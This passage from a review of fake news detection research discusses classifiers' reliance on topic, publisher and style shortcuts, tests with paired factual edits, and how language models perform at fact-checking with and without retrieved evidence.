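| Other questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Holding out the pandemic did not lower scores, in sharp contrast to Wu and Hooi's results. The difference probably comes from the labels. Twitter15 and Twitter16 assign labels by event, so a model has little information to help it classify a new one. Here the labels are assigned by publisher, and most of the publishers that wrote about COVID-19 were already in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues observe that established publishers seem to have covered the pandemic in much the same way as earlier news. A good score on a new event is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge claims about that event.

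New topics and new publishers each lowered performance by roughly 0.1. Most publishers in the topic test were familiar, as were most topics in the publisher test. No test removed both familiar topics and familiar publishers, so a model could still use one when the other was missing.

Performance fell much more when a whole political side was missing from training. A model trained without right-leaning publishers did only a little better than guessing on their articles. Bozarth and Budak found that all five of their classifiers wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative sites more often than those from credible liberal ones. One explanation they give is that the training data included few liberal fake news sites. A model trained on such data can use political vocabulary, which reveals both the subject and the kind of publisher, as a shortcut.

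Verhoeven and colleagues also tested how many publishers a training set needs. They kept only the most prolific publisher for each kind of source (reliable, questionable and so on), which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The performance gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to an average of 0.5, then shrank when they included two or three publishers of each kind. This result is a reason for caution with corpora like ISOT, which has only one source of real news.

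Yet their model had not simply memorized all 488 publishers. When they trained it to name an article's publisher, it reached an MCC of only 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the most prolific ones. They had removed duplicates and self-references and used many publishers, which may have made memorizing harder than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The model still did better on publishers it had seen more of, with each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplying the odds of a correct prediction by 1.91.

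### Language models without training on the labels

A large language model can classify an article from a written instruction, without any training on the corpus. Used this way, it cannot learn that corpus's link between topic and label.

Wan and colleagues compared two such models, Mistral and Llama 3, with trained detectors in a second set of experiments. This time they planted the shortcuts. A language model rewrote each text to be, for example, emotionally positive or negative while keeping its content. In training, each tone went with one label, and in the test set the pairing was reversed. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets, in percent:

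| Model | Original texts | Sentiment planted | Simple or complex words planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained) | 78.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Mistral (prompted) | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 (prompted) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the prompted models rely less on superficial clues and can capture deeper meaning, but the steady scores could have other explanations. The prompted models were never trained on the misleading training set, so they had not learned associations from it that the test could reverse. Their scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not fall much further. Rewriting the texts hardly affected the prompted models, but the results don't show that they judged the content well.

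The trained detectors' collapse is more informative because DeBERTa had learned the planted sentiment itself. Training on the texts with planted sentiment improved its ability to classify the sentiment of unrelated texts, including film reviews, by up to 26.7%, although the training used no sentiment labels.

Newer prompted models have done better. Verhoeven and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on a sample of 28,000 articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached an MCC of 0.46 and DeepSeek Reasoner 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained DeBERTa. An earlier prompted model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had reached only 0.25 on the full collection. Much stronger models than the two from 2025 have since come out.

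Part of the improvement may come from what the models had already learned about the reliability of sources, since their written steps often referred to publishers and people quoted in the article. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore warn that the scores probably overestimate how well these models would do on unfamiliar material. Judging a story by its source's record is reasonable, and human readers do it too. But removing a publisher from a training set no longer ensures that the model has not seen it, because the publisher may have appeared in the model's earlier training data. A fair test would need outlets and events that appeared only after that data ended.

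## Changing what a text claims while keeping its vocabulary

A classifier that does well on new topics and new publishers may still be using some other shortcut. The sensitivity test mentioned earlier is a more direct check, because it changes a fact and leaves almost every other word alone. Here is an invented pair:

- Senator Dana Whitlock voted for the measles vaccine bill on Tuesday.
- Senator Dana Whitlock voted against the measles vaccine bill on Tuesday.

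Suppose she voted for it, so the first sentence is true and the second is false. They share a subject, a style and all their names, so a classifier that relies on any of these will score them about the same. Some simple classifiers couldn't do otherwise. Common stop-word lists contain both "for" and "against", and without those words the two sentences are identical. (UNMASK makes the opposite kind of edit, which removes a suspected shortcut and keeps the correct label.)

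Pair accuracy, the strictest way to score such a test, is the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. A model that always gives both versions the same label has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of zero. A model can label both versions correctly only if its prediction changes between them, so pair accuracy cannot exceed the share of pairs in which the prediction changes.

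### Negations, names and adverbs

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, made three kinds of edit to political texts to test whether a model combines words into a meaning, has learned which party a politician belongs to, and reacts to intensifying adverbs. They trained one BERT model on LIAR, with its six ratings merged into "real" and "fake", and another on a Kaggle collection of articles from the 2016 election. The last two columns give the share of predictions that changed.

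| Edit | Example | Correct response | LIAR | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove "not" | The source of the hacked emails "is not Russia" becomes "is Russia" | Change | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap a politician for one from the other party | John Kerry becomes Sarah Sanders | Change | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove an intensifying adverb | "totally broken" becomes "broken" | No change | 0.0% | 0.9% |

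The Kaggle model had an accuracy of 98.8% on unedited texts, yet negation changed only 0.3% of its predictions, fewer than removing an adverb did. If every negation had reversed the truth, the model's pair accuracy would have been 0.3% at most. Some negations certainly didn't reverse it, because a script made the edits by looking for verbs such as "is" and "should", and putting "not" into an invented story doesn't necessarily make it true. But even if only half had, a model that tracked truth would have changed its predictions far more often.

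The LIAR model looks more responsive, and Flores and Hao suggest that this is because LIAR's statements focus more on facts. Another possible explanation is that the model learned very little. Its accuracy was 57.5%, while calling every LIAR statement real would give about 56%, based on Verma's figures. Such a model probably makes many predictions close to the threshold, where a small change in the text can flip them. Changing one word also alters a larger share of an 18-word statement than of an article.

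Swapping politicians had the largest effect on both models, but the predictions could have been based on the names alone rather than on who had said or done what. If "Sanders" appeared mostly in fake articles, replacing "Kerry" with "Sanders" would push the prediction towards "fake" whatever the sentence claimed. A useful control would make the same swaps in statements that are false with either name.

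The adverb test has the opposite weakness, because a model whose output doesn't change after small edits passes automatically. Flores and Hao acknowledge that their models may have been unresponsive to such edits.

Flores and Hao also estimated how much each word contributed to the Kaggle model's predictions. Frequent names such as Trump, Hillary and Obama had average contributions close to zero, while names that occurred only once or twice, such as Sanford and Gore, had some of the most extreme averages. They think that frequent names appear in too many publications to mark either class. Part of the pattern is statistical, because an average over one or two occurrences is more likely to be extreme. A frequent name may also push some articles towards "fake" and others towards "real", so that its contributions cancel out. Still, the result fits Eshuijs and colleagues' finding that rare names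 can strongly affect a classifier.

### True and false text from the same author

In most fake news corpora, different writers produced the true and false texts. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) removed that difference by having one language model, Grover, write both. Grover's developers had trained it on news and paired it with a detector of machine-written articles.

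Grover generated answers to questions about CNN articles. Annotators discarded the 29% that made no sense and marked the rest true or false. Schuster and colleagues then added each remaining answer to the end of its article and trained the detector to find the false ones. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. In a second version, people wrote the true answers and Grover generated only the others. Accuracy rose to 83%, so part of a detector's accuracy can come from recognizing whether a person or Grover wrote the answer.

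Even the detector's 71% accuracy is partly an artefact of answer length. An answer counted as false if it contained a single false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. The detector's accuracy was 62% on answers of up to ten words.

In another experiment, Schuster and colleagues edited New York Times articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding the same number elsewhere, so that the detector couldn't rely on the number of negations. With two edits per article the detector's accuracy was 53%, little better than guessing, and with ten it was 65%. These figures don't show whether the detector improved by picking up contradictions or only by picking up sentences that sounded odd. In one edited article, for example, a senator insists that a law is "not federal law" after the reporter has said that it is.

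Human readers also struggled without outside information. A volunteer who judged Grover's answers from the text alone had an F1 of 0.68, while another who could look things up reached 0.84. The gap is large, although it comes from only two people and about a hundred examples. Readers of the Times articles missed many of the edited ones. Schuster and colleagues found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the articles they missed. In the rest, the label "fake" was doubtful.

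### Giving the model evidence

A model that receives only the sentence about Whitlock may have no information about how she voted, so it could interpret "for" and "against" correctly and still give both versions the same score. Failing a paired edit therefore shows that the model's predictions don't follow the truth in those cases, but not that the model relies on topic. A model that relies on style would also fail, as would one that lacks the relevant fact.

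Some systems receive evidence along with the claim, which removes part of this excuse. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, in *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021), asked whether such systems compare the two. They took claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, searched Google for each one and kept the ten short extracts it returned, leaving out the site that had checked the claim. They then trained models on the claim, the evidence or both. These are BERT's macro F1 scores on claims from the site it was trained on:

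| Input | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.312 | 0.282 |
| Evidence | 0.321 | 0.359 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.313 | 0.292 |

A model that saw only the evidence, without the claim, did best on both sites. The search results must therefore differ between true and false claims in some way that predicts the verdict. One reason could be that they include extracts from other fact-checkers. Hansen and colleagues point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same evidence, in which case a model that ignores the claim must get one of them wrong.

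Their result doesn't prove that the models never compared claim and evidence. All the scores are low, and adding the claim helped slightly in some comparisons, such as with a random forest on PolitiFact.

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in another paper titled *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected that BERT was reacting to the tone of the evidence. They removed possible cues to tone and measured how much the claim added, which is the score with both inputs minus the score with evidence alone. One of their methods was to delete stop words, which makes it a retraining deletion of very frequent words. These are the macro F1 scores for Snopes:

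| Words kept | Claim and evidence | Evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.295 | 0.298 | −0.003 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.340 | 0.294 | +0.046 |
| All except stop words | 0.304 | 0.261 | +0.043 |

Kelk and colleagues conclude that the models now needed the claims in order to reason. But the two gains have different causes. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives improved the model that saw both inputs and hardly affected the evidence-only model, while deleting stop words mostly made the evidence-only model worse. A claim can also raise the score without any reasoning, because claims contain shortcuts of their own. On PolitiFact, the model that saw both inputs scored below the evidence-only model whatever they removed, though the difference rose from −0.038 to −0.003 at best. They also tried many combinations, so some of the best results may be due to chance.

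### Current models, with and without search

Large language models contain far more knowledge than BERT, but none about events after their training ended. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on facts chosen to postdate the training of every model in the study. Without search, Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. News classifiers face this problem every day because news is recent.

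In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models from 2024 and early 2025 on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or say they lacked information. Without search, the standard models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing. Models that reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Some of these low scores may reflect sensible caution, because declining to answer never matches a rating.

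Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited any source. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model reached 0.90. Neither gain shows much about how well the models weigh evidence. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the article that had rated the claim. In those cases, the model could have copied the answer.

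Poor search results can make a fact-checking model less accurate. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model with and without retrieved evidence. On claims from the open web, evidence raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older model with 70 billion parameters, from 64.0% to 70.8%. On social media posts about the climate, paired with scientific abstracts, evidence lowered its accuracy from 53.9% to 34.5%. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could also score lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. Replacing the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by human annotators improved the Llama models by 14 to 22 points on all four datasets.

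Current models are good at noticing a changed fact when they are given the right evidence. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on scientific claims, each accompanied by a table or figure that supports it and a copy with a small alteration, such as a different number in one cell. The test follows the same logic as the Whitlock pair, except that the evidence changes instead of the claim. Claude Fable 5 picked the version that supported the claim 97.7% of the time when shown both together, but got both right in only 74.4% of the pairs when it judged each version separately.

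The gap between the two figures matters for news because someone reading an article has only one version. A model given both versions only has to decide which fits the claim better, but a model given one has to decide whether it fits well enough. When the models that Bao and colleagues combined were uncertain, they tended to predict "supported". Bao and colleagues scored above 98% in the official competition, but they used the fact that each repeated claim had one supporting and one altered version, which no newsroom could do.

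Their remaining errors show how hard it is to make good edits. Swapping two labels in a chart's legend can make the claim wrong but leave the chart consistent, with no sign of tampering. In another pair, the edit made a result more statistically significant and left the claim true.

### Edits that give themselves away

An edited text can also be too easy to spot. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, instructs a language model to change one key fact in a real article and keep the other details accurate. If only the false version passes through a language model, a detector can learn to recognize machine writing, as Grover's did. Rewriting the true version in the same way avoids this. Editing some false statements into true ones also helps, because signs of editing then don't predict the label.

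*Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) used harmless edits as a control when testing detectors that receive a picture with the text. A language model helped write descriptions of 100 news photographs, then made four false versions of each by changing a single stretch of words. Each description also had four small edits that kept its meaning, and a paraphrase. The two detectors compared labelled all of these harmless versions "real", so they weren't flagging text just because it had changed.

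A person should still check the edits. Rewriting articles in a different tone, as Wan and colleagues did, can accidentally alter facts. For a similar experiment, *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) had an expert compare 30 rewritten articles with the originals and record whether any fact had changed. A test built on factual edits needs a similar comparison to confirm that the intended fact changed and nothing else did.
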